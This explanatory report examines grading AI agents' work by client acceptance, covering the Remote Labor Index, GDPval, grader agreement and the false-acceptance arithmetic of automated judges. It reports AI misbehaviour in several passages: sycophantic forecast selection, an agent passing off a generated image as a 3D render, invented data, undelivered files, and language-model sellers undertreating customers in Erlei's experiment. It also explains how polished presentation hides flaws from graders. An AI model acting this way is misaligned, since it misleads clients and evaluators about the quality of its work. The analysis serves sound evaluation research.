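# Client acceptance as the standard for grading AI agents' work

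## What it means to grade work by acceptance

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to work through a job in many steps, such as opening files, running software and searching the web. Agents now hand in finished reports, spreadsheets, designs and code. Each piece of finished work, with all its files, is called a deliverable. One proposal is to grade deliverables by whether a paying client would accept them, the test that freelance and consulting markets already use. Acceptance is the decision to take a deliverable as the commissioned work without asking for further revision, and in a contract it also has legal effects.

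Suppose a car-parts maker is considering a second factory and commissions an agent to report on the world market for electric vehicles. In the brief, a written description of the work, the client asks for sales forecasts, a comparison of the main manufacturers and a recommendation. The agent sends back a forty-page report and a spreadsheet.

"Good" could mean several things. A program could confirm that the files open, the links work and the columns add up. Someone could check the report against a list of what the brief asked for. An analyst could compare it with a reference deliverable, which is a professional's finished version of the same job. Or the client could read it, pay and go on to make the decision.

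These tests can disagree. Li, Lu and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same job as an example in *DelegateEval*, a framework for evaluating agent platforms that they have not yet run on any model. They argue that working links, plentiful citations and full tables each establish one condition, but none shows that the whole study is acceptable. A qualified reviewer still has to check whether the sources support the conclusions and whether the tables mix incompatible statistical definitions. If one forecast counts plug-in hybrids as electric and another leaves them out, a table that combines the two will pass every arithmetic check and still mislead the client. The report then lacks correctness, whatever anyone thinks of it, because it contains a material error and does not do its job.

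### Four readings of acceptance

"Would a client accept it?" sounds like a single question, but people who grade agents ask at least four versions of it.

The most literal version of this standard requires a real client who pays. *Towards Real-World Evaluation of Agentic Work in Freelance Marketplaces* comes close, with a benchmark drawn from fixed-price jobs in which the client accepted the work and the freelancer was paid, typically between $35 and $250. But the client accepted the original work, and no client is waiting for the result when a model later attempts the same brief. Payment also reflects more than quality. *Tendem* (2026), which describes a platform that combines AI with human workers, assumes that customers weigh quality, time and price. The parts maker might accept a mediocre report because it was cheap and arrived before the board meeting.

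*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) applies a reasonable-client standard to freelance projects, in which the grader asks whether a sensible hypothetical client would accept the work. This removes some of the noise that a particular client's haste or odd tastes would add, and it lets different graders answer the same question about the same files. But nobody involved has money at stake or needs the work for a real project.

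Alternatively, a professional can decide on the client's behalf whether to accept the work. An experienced market analyst would probably catch the muddle over hybrids, but it is less clear whether the analyst would also weigh the report as its buyer does. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that little is known about what leads expert graders to think like customers with money at stake rather than go by superficial features. Developers can also use an AI system as the judge, but they then have to ask whether it, too, judges as the client would.

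Finally, acceptance can mean that the work meets a list of acceptance criteria. In *UpBench* (2025), a benchmark of freelance jobs, graders mark each criterion as passed, failed or skipped, under instructions to "focus on contract compliance, not work quality beyond the stated criteria". This version is the easiest to repeat and to argue about, since everyone can see the list. But flawed work can pass if the list is inadequate. If the parts maker asked only for ten forecasts with sources, ten forecasts that cannot sensibly be compared would be accepted.

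So the same forty pages could meet the listed criteria, be rejected by the analyst and still earn the fee. A figure for how much of an agent's work is "acceptable" means little unless the reader knows who judged the work and what they looked at.

### The case for the standard

The best argument for acceptance is that tests cannot check every requirement. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that carry out delegated digital work, describes rule-based checks as clear and repeatable but limited to the requirements their tests cover. It still treats expert judgement as the reference for open-ended professional work. Nobody has a program that decides whether a recommendation follows from forty pages of evidence, or whether a board could act on it. A written checklist helps, but Mazeika and colleagues found that work could satisfy a checklist's items and still fall short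 of professional standards.

Acceptance is also connected to economic value in a way that an exam score is not. Clients commission reports to help them make decisions, and a report that has to be rewritten has not yet saved anyone the work. But the connection is loose, because payment reflects what the client believed the report was worth on delivery, and it may take years to see from the outcome of the decision whether that belief was right.

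Grading by acceptance also means judging the whole job. *DeliverBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 11 professional projects from real materials with the help of 13 domain experts and divided them into 150 subtasks. The agents kept working from their own earlier files as new materials and client feedback came in, so an early mistake could carry through to the end. All seven systems scored 11.3 to 18.5 points lower out of 100 on the final package than on the subtasks, and the best final score was 65.0. In one package, the closing memo and the task register gave different accounts of what was currently holding up the work. In another, the register still listed as active a design decision that the project had already dropped.

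The final package is also graded on criteria that don't apply to the subtasks, such as consistency between files and readiness for handover, so the gap does not purely measure how well the parts fit together. But a client would care about those criteria. If the summary of the vehicle report gives one growth rate and the spreadsheet gives another, it hardly matters that each looked fine when graded alone.

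### What the client can see

The parts maker commissioned the report on the electric-vehicle market because it did not know that market, which also makes the report hard for it to judge. Li and colleagues describe the same difficulty for clients without expertise, who may be unable to tell that working code has broken some existing function, or that a report full of charts rests on an unsuitable analysis.

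Economists classify goods by whether and when buyers can judge their quality. In 1970 Phillip Nelson separated search goods from experience goods. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of a search good, which buyers can inspect before paying, and wine as an example of an experience good, which buyers judge by drinking it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using them. The usual examples are car repairs, medical treatment and taxi rides through an unfamiliar city.

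A market report has all three kinds of quality. The parts maker can see at once whether all the sections are there. It has to try updating the spreadsheet to learn whether that is easy. It may never learn whether the forecast was sound, because the factory could fail in a recession no analyst could have foreseen, or prosper despite a bad report. The client accepts the report at delivery, when it has seen the first kind of quality, a little of the second and almost none of the third. Expert work can contain many latent defects, which are flaws that reasonable inspection at delivery would not reveal.

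How sellers use this advantage depends on what buyers can check. In *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) imagine a garage whose customer pays only if the car runs. A dishonest garage will fix the car but bill for a bigger repair than it did. If the customer asks to see the replaced part, the garage can no longer charge for a part it never changed, but it can still replace parts that were working. The closest equivalent in a market report is the list of sources, which lets the client confirm that the documents exist but not that the conclusions follow from them.

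The buyer's own knowledge matters too. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Doctors may differ from other patients in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive. Still, a service may not be a credence good for a buyer who can make the diagnosis, and a market-research firm could quite easily check a report that the parts maker has to take on trust.

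Buyers can also be right to buy in a market that often leaves their problems unsolved. In the experiments in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025), each consumer was equally likely to have a big or a small problem. An expensive treatment solved both, and a cheap one solved only the small problem. A solved problem was worth 10 points to the consumer, and staying out of the market was worth 1.6. With no rules on the experts, standard theory predicts that they will charge 3 points and always give the cheap treatment. Consumers should still buy, because a 50% chance of 10 points, minus the price of 3, averages 2 points, which is more than 1.6. The theory therefore predicts that everyone buys and no big problem is solved.

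Human experts in such experiments tend to be more honest than the theory predicts. Language models in the expert's role were not reliably so. When consumers could verify which treatment they had received, and the models had data from earlier human trading, the models set prices that attracted more customers and then undertreated them on a large scale. Erlei's experiment therefore shows an AI seller winning more customers while serving them badly, but it measures willingness to buy rather than acceptance of finished work, because consumers committed before treatment.

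Clients also cannot be sure how a deliverable was made. In the surveys behind *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), 63.5% of freelancers believed that clients could usually spot AI use from the work product alone. Clients rated their own ability to do this at 3.11 on a five-point scale, barely above the midpoint. These ratings measure confidence, and clients' actual skill could be better or worse.

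### The arithmetic of an acceptance rate

A client may accept work that is materially flawed (false acceptance) or reject work that is sound (false rejection). An acceptance rate therefore depends on both kinds of mistake as well as on the quality of the work.

Let c be the share of deliverables that are sound. Clients accept sound work at rate s and flawed work at rate f. The overall acceptance rate A is then

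A = s·c + f·(1 − c).

Suppose 60 of 100 market reports are sound (c = 0.6), and clients accept 90% of sound reports (s = 0.9) and 30% of flawed ones (f = 0.3). They then accept 54 sound reports and 12 flawed ones, so about 18% of the 66 accepted reports are flawed.

Now suppose the developer improves only how the agent presents its reports. Cleaner charts and a more confident-sounding summary make flawed reports harder to spot, so f rises to 0.7.

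| Out of 100 reports | f = 0.3 | f = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, client accepts | 54 | 54 |
| Sound, client rejects (false rejection) | 6 | 6 |
| Flawed, client accepts (false acceptance) | 12 | 28 |
| Flawed, client rejects | 28 | 12 |
| Total acceptances | 66 | 82 |
| Flawed share of acceptances | 18% | 34% |

Acceptance has gone up by 16 points, but the work has not improved. Before the change in presentation, each extra point of c added only s − f, or 0.6 of a point, to the acceptance rate. Getting the same 16 points through better analysis would have meant raising the share of sound reports from 60% to about 87%. After the change, an extra point of c adds just 0.2 of a point. If f reaches s, the acceptance rate no longer depends on quality.

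The formula is an old one from the statistics of imperfect tests, where s is the sensitivity and 1 − f the specificity. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls it the "classical misclassification relationship". *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to automated judges and includes an example with the same rates of 0.9 and 0.3. At those rates, the raw score is too high when less than 75% of a system's output is correct and too low when more than 75% is. At exactly 75%, the errors cancel out, with 7.5 false acceptances and 7.5 false rejections in every 100 outputs.

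One can also run the formula backwards, with a correction that Lee and colleagues credit to Rogan and Gladen in 1978:

c = (A − f) / (s − f).

With A = 0.66, this gives the correct 0.6. But the calculation requires s and f, and measuring them takes a sample of work whose soundness somebody has established independently. An ordinary client has no such sample. An old sample can also mislead. An evaluator who measured f at 0.3 before the change in presentation, and then saw acceptance rise to 82%, would calculate that 87% of the reports were sound, when the true figure was still 60%.

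An automated judge can greatly undercount defects. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines one that caught about a fifth of the defect patterns in transaction agents' work. If such a judge reports defects in 10% of cases and never raises a false alarm, the true rate is about 50%. The paper treats this as an order-of-magnitude estimate, partly because the judge's catch rate was measured on defect patterns, while the calculation needs a rate for individual conversation turns. It concludes more firmly that when a judge misses most defects, a reported rate near zero is almost no evidence of how many there are.

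The formula simplifies by treating all work as either sound or flawed, though a misspelt company name and a mistaken forecast are different kinds of flaw. It also uses a single average, f, for defects that are easy to see and defects that are nearly invisible. If an agent improved both its analysis and its presentation, c and f would both rise, and the acceptance rate alone would not show how much each had risen.

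In the example, f rose because a developer polished the presentation. Training can have the same effect without anyone intending it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Typically, people compare or score the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training then adjusts the first model to earn higher predicted ratings. Training therefore reinforces whatever raised approval, whether a sounder answer or a flaw that the raters missed.

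Sycophancy is telling people what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or useful to them. It can take the form of praise or agreement with a mistaken belief, but it can also affect the content of the work delivered. An agent working for the parts maker would be sycophantic if it picked the more optimistic forecasts because the brief showed that the directors already wanted their factory.

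## The Remote Labor Index: would a reasonable client accept it?

In October 2025, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, published the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 freelance projects. To grade work on these projects, they paid several people to examine the same deliverable and then checked their verdicts, which an ordinary client cannot do.

### From a brief to a verdict

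Each project consists of a brief, a folder of input files and a reference deliverable made by a professional. In one project, a client wants a bathroom redesigned and the rest of the flat furnished. The client supplies a scanned floor plan in metric units, photographs of the site and some extra measurements. The brief calls for three bathroom designs, each with a sheet of materials and at least three renders (realistic images made from a 3D model), plus the 3D files. It also calls for six furniture layouts with the main dimensions in feet and inches, and for lighting, electrical, flooring and toilet-installation plans for whichever layout the designer picks. A complete submission has more than two dozen files.

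Mazeika and colleagues bought most of the projects from freelancers who had already done the work. They recruited 358 of them on the marketplace Upwork, where they had worked an average of 2,341 hours, and paid them about $41 per sample. Each freelancer supplied the brief, the input files and the finished work, and usually reported how long the job had taken and what it had cost. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few very large projects raised the averages to 28.9 hours and $632.60. Clients had paid for most of this work, so a real client had already accepted the typical reference deliverable.

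The agent receives the brief and the input files and is told not to ask questions. A grader then studies the brief and the reference deliverable, opens the agent's files in a web-based viewer, scores them on a three-point scale and justifies the score in writing. A 1 means the agent's work satisfies the brief less well than the reference, or is much lower in quality, so that a reasonable client would reject it. A 2 means it satisfies the brief as well as the reference and "would be accepted by a reasonable client as the commissioned work". A 3 means it also beats the reference on overall quality. Three graders work independently and the majority decides. The headline score, called the automation rate, is the percentage of projects that receive a 2 or a 3.

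The "reasonable client" standard, which resembles the law's reasonable person, is meant to keep graders' own tastes out of their verdicts. Graders were also trained not to penalize an agent for leaving out a minor item if the professional's reference work had left it out too.

The team first tried a detailed rubric for each project, but work can meet every requirement on a checklist and still be bad. For example, every bathroom render could meet the required 1,200 pixels and show a room that nobody would want to build. The team therefore switched to an overall judgement, modelled on how experts review scientific papers and grant applications. Graders can go straight to the worst problem instead of working through a list. The drawback is that two graders can both give a 1 for unrelated reasons, and only their written justifications will show the difference.

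The scale also combines the question of whether a client would accept the work with the question of whether it is as good as the professional's. A bathroom design might be a little worse than the professional's and still be good enough to accept, particularly at a lower price. In the 2025 tests, an AI deliverable cost $2.34 on average to produce, and many clients would accept a slightly worse design for that amount. Neither a 1 nor a 2 properly describes such work, and a grader who takes the comparison seriously will probably fail it. In this respect the index is stricter than the market, because it requires work as good as a paid professional's.

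Graders can also compare the agent's work with a professional's, which a real client can't do. When a grader has a professional's design for the same bathroom open next to the agent's, a missing electrical plan or a misplaced wall is much easier to notice.

### From 2.5% to 41.3%

At launch, the best agent was Manus, a commercial product, which passed 2.5% of projects. The table shows the main scores since then, and its last column converts each rate into whole projects.

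| Reported | System | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

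Manus's six successes were mostly small jobs, together worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. The failures in 2025 were often crude. About 36% of the deliverables were incomplete and 18% had corrupt or unusable files. One common fault was a video far shorter than the client had asked for, such as eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

The July 2026 scores come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives an earlier rate of 16.1% for Fable 5. That rate covered only 218 projects because the US government restricted access to the model before graders could score the rest. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects, its rate would have been 14.6%, so leaving them out made little difference.

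By July, the agents' working conditions had improved as well as the models. In 2025 the testers capped spending at $30 per project, and the agents that operated a desktop had an hour by default. In 2026 each agent had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a powerful graphics processor when the job needed one. The budget was $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5. These conditions are closer to how a business would use an agent on a real commission. But the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% reflects both better models and better working conditions, and the published scores do not separate their effects.

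Anthropic, the model's developer, reported the 41.3% in *Claude Fable 5.2*. The score appears there in a table of benchmark results that doesn't name the graders, and readers are referred to a separate document for the methods. A footnote marks one robotics test as run internally, but the Remote Labor Index has no such note. Scale AI's graders probably scored Fable 5.2, since Scale AI runs the index's manual grading and 230 of the 240 projects are private. Even so, a figure this important should come with the grader's name. The 41.3% was still the highest published score in early December 2026.

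Scale AI's public *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard gives no margins of error. If the 240 projects were a random sample of similar jobs, sampling error would put Manus's rate between roughly 1% and 5%, and Fable 5.2's between roughly 35% and 48%. GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 are effectively tied, with one project between them. Fable 5.2's lead over both is much too big to be luck in the choice of projects.

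In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) takes this one jump as sufficient evidence that the model can handle tasks that were previously impossible. Mowshowitz also notes that Fable 5.2 still trails Opus 5.5 on two measures where a judge evaluates the deliverable, and considers those measures not fully objective. But the Remote Labor Index also relies on judges, so the strength of the evidence from the jump depends on how well they judge.

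### Eleven minutes per verdict

Graders spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each verdict and were told to take no more than 20. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours, about sixty times as long. The three graders on a project together spent about 34 minutes.

For the bathroom, 20 minutes is enough to see whether the renders look professional and all six furniture layouts are there, but hardly enough to check every conversion from metres to feet and inches, or whether the toilet will fit where it is drawn. The contractor would find any mistakes in those details later.

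The average grading time is less damning than it looks because it mostly reflects failures. Graders in 2025 rejected about 98 of every 100 deliverables, and they were told to stop as soon as they found a flaw that made the work unusable. Some flaws, such as an empty folder, take far less than 20 minutes to find. Mazeika and colleagues do not separately report how long graders spent on work they accepted, which is what matters for false acceptance.

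Whether a short inspection is enough also depends on what the verdict is for. Clients do not spend 11 hours checking 11 hours of work, and some would approve the bathroom after flicking through the pictures. A short inspection may therefore predict acceptance quite well but be a poor test of correctness.

The time limit becomes more of a problem as the work improves. Another project in the index asks for a 3D model and renders of a client's engagement ring, with its emerald-cut stone replaced by a marquise (a pointed oval). Scale AI describes an agent's attempt at a job of this kind in 2025, which anyone could have rejected. The agent ignored the client's picture and sent two newly generated images of rings that did not match each other.

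Fable 5's ring in 2026 was far better. The Center for AI Safety still considered it unprofessional on closer examination, because the prongs, the small claws that hold the stone, were rounded and showed little effort. Someone who just wants to propose might not look at the prongs as a jeweller would, and the instruction to imagine a reasonable client doesn't specify how much that client knows about rings. In this case the Center judged the ring as a professional would, which makes the index stricter than many real clients would be.

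In July the Center for AI Safety found that agents did no worse, and possibly a little better, on projects that had taken people longer. It attributes this to the uneven abilities of AI. Agents still fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they can do hours' worth of human coding in minutes. That explanation is plausible, but the 20-minute limit on inspections may also contribute. Evaluators can't check a 100-hour project as thoroughly as a two-hour one in that time, so they could miss more of its flaws. Comparing pass rates under short and long inspections would show whether this matters.

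### What 94.4% agreement shows

Mazeika and colleagues report that their graders agreed 94.4% of the time. This is weak evidence of careful grading, because graders will almost always agree when almost everything fails. Suppose two graders ignore the work and each accept a random 2.5% of it. They will both reject 0.975 × 0.975 ≈ 95.06% of deliverables and both accept another 0.06%, so they will agree on about 95.1%, slightly more than the real graders did.

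That does not mean the real graders were guessing. The agreement expected by chance depends on how often individual graders voted yes, which the paper does not report. Yes votes were probably more common than final passes, because a deliverable passes only if at least two of the three graders vote yes. If individual graders voted yes 5% of the time, two graders guessing at that rate would agree on 90.5% of deliverables, and 94.4% would be a real improvement on chance. The appendices do not define agreement either. They say only that the team revised the instructions until agreement reached at least 85% on a random subset of projects, and that the final version reached 94.4%.

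Assuming the figure refers to passing or failing, it can be used to estimate how many deliverables the graders split on. If all three agreed on 94.4% of deliverables, they split on 5.6%, or about 13 out of 240. If instead 94.4% is the share of pairs of graders who agreed, they split on 8.4%, or about 20, because two of the three pairs disagree in every two-to-one vote. Either way, the graders split on more deliverables than the best agent's six passing projects, so overall agreement was high despite a lot of doubt about the work that came close to passing.

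Other evidence suggests that the graders were responding to real differences. They also compared pairs of AI deliverables and said which was better or whether the two were tied. They gave the same answer 56.9% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choices among three options, and picked opposite winners only 5.9% of the time.

The same 94.4% agreement would be much more impressive today. If graders accept 41.3% of the work, two graders guessing at that rate would agree only about 52% of the time. However, in July 2026 Scale AI's leaderboard still carried the figure from the 2025 study. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as deliverables became more complex, and proposed using more experienced graders and longer inspections to address this.

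### Checks on the graders

False acceptances are a particular danger when success is rare. Suppose 2% of the agents' work is sound and 3% of the rest wrongly passes final grading. Out of 240 deliverables, about five sound ones and seven flawed ones would then pass, so most of the reported successes would be mistakes. A majority vote helps if the graders make mistakes independently. If three graders each pass 3% of flawed work, a majority will pass only about 0.3% of it. But voting doesn't catch a flaw that all three miss for the same reason, such as a wrong measurement that nobody checks.

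As a stronger safeguard, Mazeika and colleagues audited every deliverable that the graders had passed, so careless approval is unlikely to have inflated the 2025 scores. They could check every pass because there were so few. Fable 5.2's score implies 99 passes for a single model, each harder to check than an empty folder or an eight-second video. Even a careful audit is limited because the auditor sees the same files as the grader, not the finished bathroom.

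Two authors also checked a sample of the rejections. They regraded work from 50 random projects and found no case in which graders had wrongly preferred the professional's version. This puts the rate of such mistakes at no more than 5.8%, with 95% confidence. If graders had wrongly rejected 5.8% of all the deliverables, the true automation rate would have been about 8%, more than three times the reported 2.5%. Because rejections were checked less thoroughly than acceptances, any remaining errors are more likely to have lowered the 2025 scores than raised them.

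The graders knew which work was the AI's, because the professional's version was labelled "reference" and the agent's "alternative", and the training materials explained the labels. The materials also listed typical AI faults, such as unreadable text in images and rooms that change from one view to the next. This information helps graders find real defects, but it may also lead them to see an odd but harmless choice as a fault because they expect one. A client who did not know that an agent did the work would not expect these faults.

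Graders could be given a second professional's work as the "alternative" to measure how often competent human work passes. Two good designers given the same bathroom will produce different designs, and graders might not judge the second to be as good as the first. If second professionals passed only 70% of the time, a score of 41.3% would be 59% of the human rate. The index doesn't include this measurement. It uses the reference deliverable as the human standard, so nobody knows what a new group of competent freelancers would score.

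### Work that the index leaves out

The 240 projects come from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. Some categories are missing because an agent cannot do the work remotely, such as local photography, and others because of the way the index is graded.

Mazeika and colleagues left out work that takes time to evaluate, such as search engine optimisation, which means changing a website so that it ranks higher in search results. The client has to wait months to see whether more visitors come, and even then may not know whether the changes were the cause. They also left out work that graders could not easily inspect in a web-based viewer, such as back-end development, which means writing the code that stores data and processes payments on a server. A shop owner can see the checkout page, for example, but may not discover that the code behind it lets two customers buy the same last item until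 it happens.

These decisions are sensible when evaluators have to reach a verdict in 20 minutes, but they select for work whose quality is visible on delivery, where acceptance is the most reliable guide. The scores are therefore least informative about jobs where a client is most likely to accept flawed work. An agent that passes on 41.3% of these projects could have a higher acceptance rate on back-end code while delivering more hidden defects.

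The filter only partly removes the problem. The index still includes some management consulting, data analysis, market research and corporate law, where a conclusion can be wrong without looking wrong. Report writing was also among the tasks that agents did well in 2025. The parts maker's report on electric vehicles could have been one of these projects, and a grader with 20 minutes would probably miss the confusion over plug-in hybrids unless the professional's totals were visibly different.

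Other exclusions make the agents look worse. The team dropped content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those jobs, so including them would have raised the scores. It also dropped work that requires conversation with the client. The index grades only the first submission, whereas a real buyer of the ring could ask for better prongs, and the agent might fix them in minutes. The automation rate is a good measure of unaided work on a certain kind of project, but not of the share of freelance work that AI can do.

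### When an AI system plays the client

Paying people to grade hundreds of projects for every new model is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge. This agent opens both deliverables in real applications, inspects them as a client would and decides whether the AI's work is acceptable. The developers adjusted its pass threshold until its combined pass rate for four earlier systems roughly matched the human graders' 3.3%. When they tried it on two newer models, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, against 6.25% for the human graders, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's work, against 8.33%.

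If the human verdicts are correct, the judge's calibration failed badly on GPT-5.5. On the earlier systems the judge passed only 3.3% of all the work, so it cannot have passed more than about 3.4% of the unacceptable work. On GPT-5.5 it passed 43 projects, while people passed 15. Even if all 15 were among the 43, the judge passed at least 28 of the 225 deliverables that people rejected, or 12.4%. Its false-acceptance rate had more than tripled, although nobody had changed the judge. The same thing happened to f in the invented example of the market reports, but here the change came between one generation of models and the next.

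The judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean an identical order. The Center for AI Safety concludes that such a judge is useful for tracking relative progress but cannot replace people in measuring how much work is acceptable. OpenAI likewise advises against fully replacing experts with the automated grader for its GDPval benchmark. Even measurements of relative progress need some care, because the judge overstated the improvement. It passed GPT-5.5 more than five times as often as the earlier systems, while people passed it a little less than twice as often.

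This is also why it matters who graded Fable 5.2. If an automated judge had produced the 41.3% and had inflated the score by the same factors, the human figure would be between 14% and 18%. There is no evidence that this happened, and the index normally uses human graders.

The Center for AI Safety says the judge failed because inspecting a deliverable properly takes the same skills as producing one. The judge has to operate professional software, which agents still do poorly. In the clearest example, GPT-5.5's bathroom, one render looked good, but the agent had made it with an image generator instead of computing it from its 3D model. The 3D model was crude and misshapen, with no surface materials. To discover this, someone has to open the 3D file and look at the geometry, and a judge that cannot reliably use the software will not do so.

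A homeowner might not do so either. Most people would look at the picture first, and it would help them imagine the new room. But the room it shows may not have the right dimensions, and a contractor couldn't build anything from the model. Whether this is a latent defect depends on what counts as reasonable inspection. The brief asked for the 3D files, so a careful client should arguably open them, but many clients have no program that can. The human graders have a viewer that displays common 3D formats, so they have a better chance of catching the fake than the client would.

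The Center for AI Safety noticed that agents tend to overrate their own work, so for the July tests it added a second agent as a critic. The critic reviews each deliverable as a demanding client would, opening the files, taking screenshots and comparing the work with the brief. The first agent then revises until the critic approves the work or the budget runs out. The Center reports that this improves results.

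Much of the improvement is probably real. If the critic flags a missing lighting plan, for example, the agent can add one before the client receives the work. But an agent that revises until one particular critic finds no more flaws will tend to leave the ones that critic misses. The loop can therefore raise the share of sound work while making the remaining flaws harder to spot, without any training of the underlying model.

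The critic may even have contributed to the automated judge's mistakes. Both are AI systems that inspect files through software they use imperfectly, so they probably overlook some of the same things. If the newer models' work had already satisfied the critic, it would have contained fewer faults that the judge could find. The Center for AI Safety does not report scores with and without the critic. If people graded versions of the same projects made with and without it, and had enough time to open every file, their grades would show how much of the gain came from better work rather than from faults becoming harder for the judge to detect.

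## Professionals as judges: GDPval, UpBench and Epoch AI's own tasks

The Remote Labor Index relies on one overall judgement, which graders had to reach within 20 minutes. Other evaluators also use people to judge on the client's behalf, but choose them from the relevant trade and ask them a different question. OpenAI asked professionals which of two deliverables was better. Upwork had experienced freelancers check work against a list of requirements. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested agents on its own staff's tasks and judged the work by the standard it expects of employees.

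### Choosing between two versions

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built the tasks from their own work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025, *GDPval*). Each task has a request, usually with files to work from, and the professional's finished deliverable, which typically represents about seven hours of work. The published scores come from 220 of the tasks.

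In GDPval, an expert from the same occupation reads the request, opens two or more unlabelled deliverables and ranks them. Unlike the Remote Labor Index's graders, GDPval's were not supposed to know which work was the AI's. Some could probably still guess, because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

Experts took over an hour on average to make each comparison in GDPval, at least five times as long as a verdict took in the Remote Labor Index, although GDPval's median job was less than half as long. OpenAI ran each model three times on every task and had three experts grade each result, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model.

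GDPval's headline score is the share of comparisons in which the expert rates the AI's work as good as or better than the professional's. Because ties count as successes, a model exactly as good as the professionals would score a little over 50%. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score in autumn 2025, at 47.6%. Developers have released several generations of models since, so the scores are now more useful for understanding the method than for judging what agents can do.

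Models did best on jobs that take a person less than two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as the jobs got longer. The Center for AI Safety found no such decline in the Remote Labor Index in July 2026. The contrast fits the suspicion that short inspections make long projects look better than they are, since experts with an hour or more are more likely to find the flaws. But the models in the July tests were also much newer, which could also explain the contrast.

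Agreement between experts averaged 71%, on a measure that counts partial agreement. Patwardhan and colleagues score a preference for the AI's work as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a preference for the professional's as 0, then subtract the gap between two experts' scores from 1. An expert who calls a tie half agrees with one who picks a winner. Two people choosing at random among the three answers would average 56%, and two people tossing coins to pick a winner would average 50%, so the experts did only 15 to 21 points better than chance.

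That is lower than the 94.4% in the Remote Labor Index, but the graders there were mostly agreeing that bad work was bad. In GDPval, too, agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell from a professional's. As agents get closer to the professional standard, one expert's verdict on a deliverable, or one client's acceptance of it, becomes weaker evidence of its quality.

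OpenAI also built an automated judge to make the same comparisons. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, five percentage points less than they agreed with each other. Counting only agreement above chance, the judge's rate was between a quarter and a third lower than the experts'. The judge runs on GPT-5, and it matched the experts less well on work by OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this to earlier evidence that models favour their own output. They also listed 12 of the 220 tasks that the judge could not grade, for example because it had no internet access or could not run the programming language.

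### What the experts noticed

The experts explained their choices in writing. When Claude, Gemini or Grok lost, the most common reason was that the model had not fully followed the instructions. Gemini and Grok often promised files they did not deliver, or ignored the data in the request. GPT-5 followed instructions best and lost mainly because of formatting. All the models sometimes invented data or miscalculated. The explanations cover only the faults the experts found, so they leave out any wrong figure that nobody recalculated.

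Appearance affected the experts' judgments. Claude Opus 4.1 stood out for document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 stood out for accuracy, and Claude won overall. Claude also led on every file type except plain text. Layout is part of a slide deck's quality, so the experts may have had good reason to reward it. The comparison between file types is rough because text-only tasks tend to come from different occupations than the others.

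An experiment with GPT-5's instructions gives a better idea of how much presentation matters. OpenAI told the model to turn every page into an image before submitting, look for cut-off or overlapping text, and avoid unusual characters. The new instructions also asked for correct and concise work, but most of the required checks concerned formatting. The black squares that had spoiled more than half of GPT-5's PDFs disappeared, and the share of PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. Experts preferred the model's work five percentage points more often.

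A client would be right to complain about black squares, so part of this gain is a real improvement. But the instructions would not have added to GPT-5's knowledge of accounting or nursing. Five points is also more than a tenth of the best model's score.

### Preferred, or good enough?

GDPval, like the Remote Labor Index, can fail work that a client would accept. It counts a success when the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's, but a client might accept something worse. And if the professional's work is itself unacceptable, a win doesn't show that a client would accept the AI's. For example, two reports on the electric-vehicle market could both confuse plug-in hybrids with fully electric cars, and the AI's could win even if a client would reject both.

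OpenAI asked other experts to rate how bad a sample of GPT-5's losses were. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". The catastrophic ratings, about 3% of the total, were for harmful or dangerously wrong work, a category that covers errors such as a mistaken diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. In another 23%, the new expert disagreed with the original verdict and thought the AI's version was better. In the remaining 48% or so, the expert found the AI's work usable but weaker than the professional's.

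These figures give a rough acceptance rate. GPT-5's win rate was 39.0%, so it lost at most 61% of comparisons. If 29% of those losses were unfit for use, then about 18% of all its work was unfit and about 82% was at least usable, which is more than double the win rate. The 82% figure is generous, because the second group of experts rated only losses, and some of the winning work could also have had serious flaws. Nearly 2% of all the work would be catastrophic, and a client might refuse to use the agent for that reason alone.

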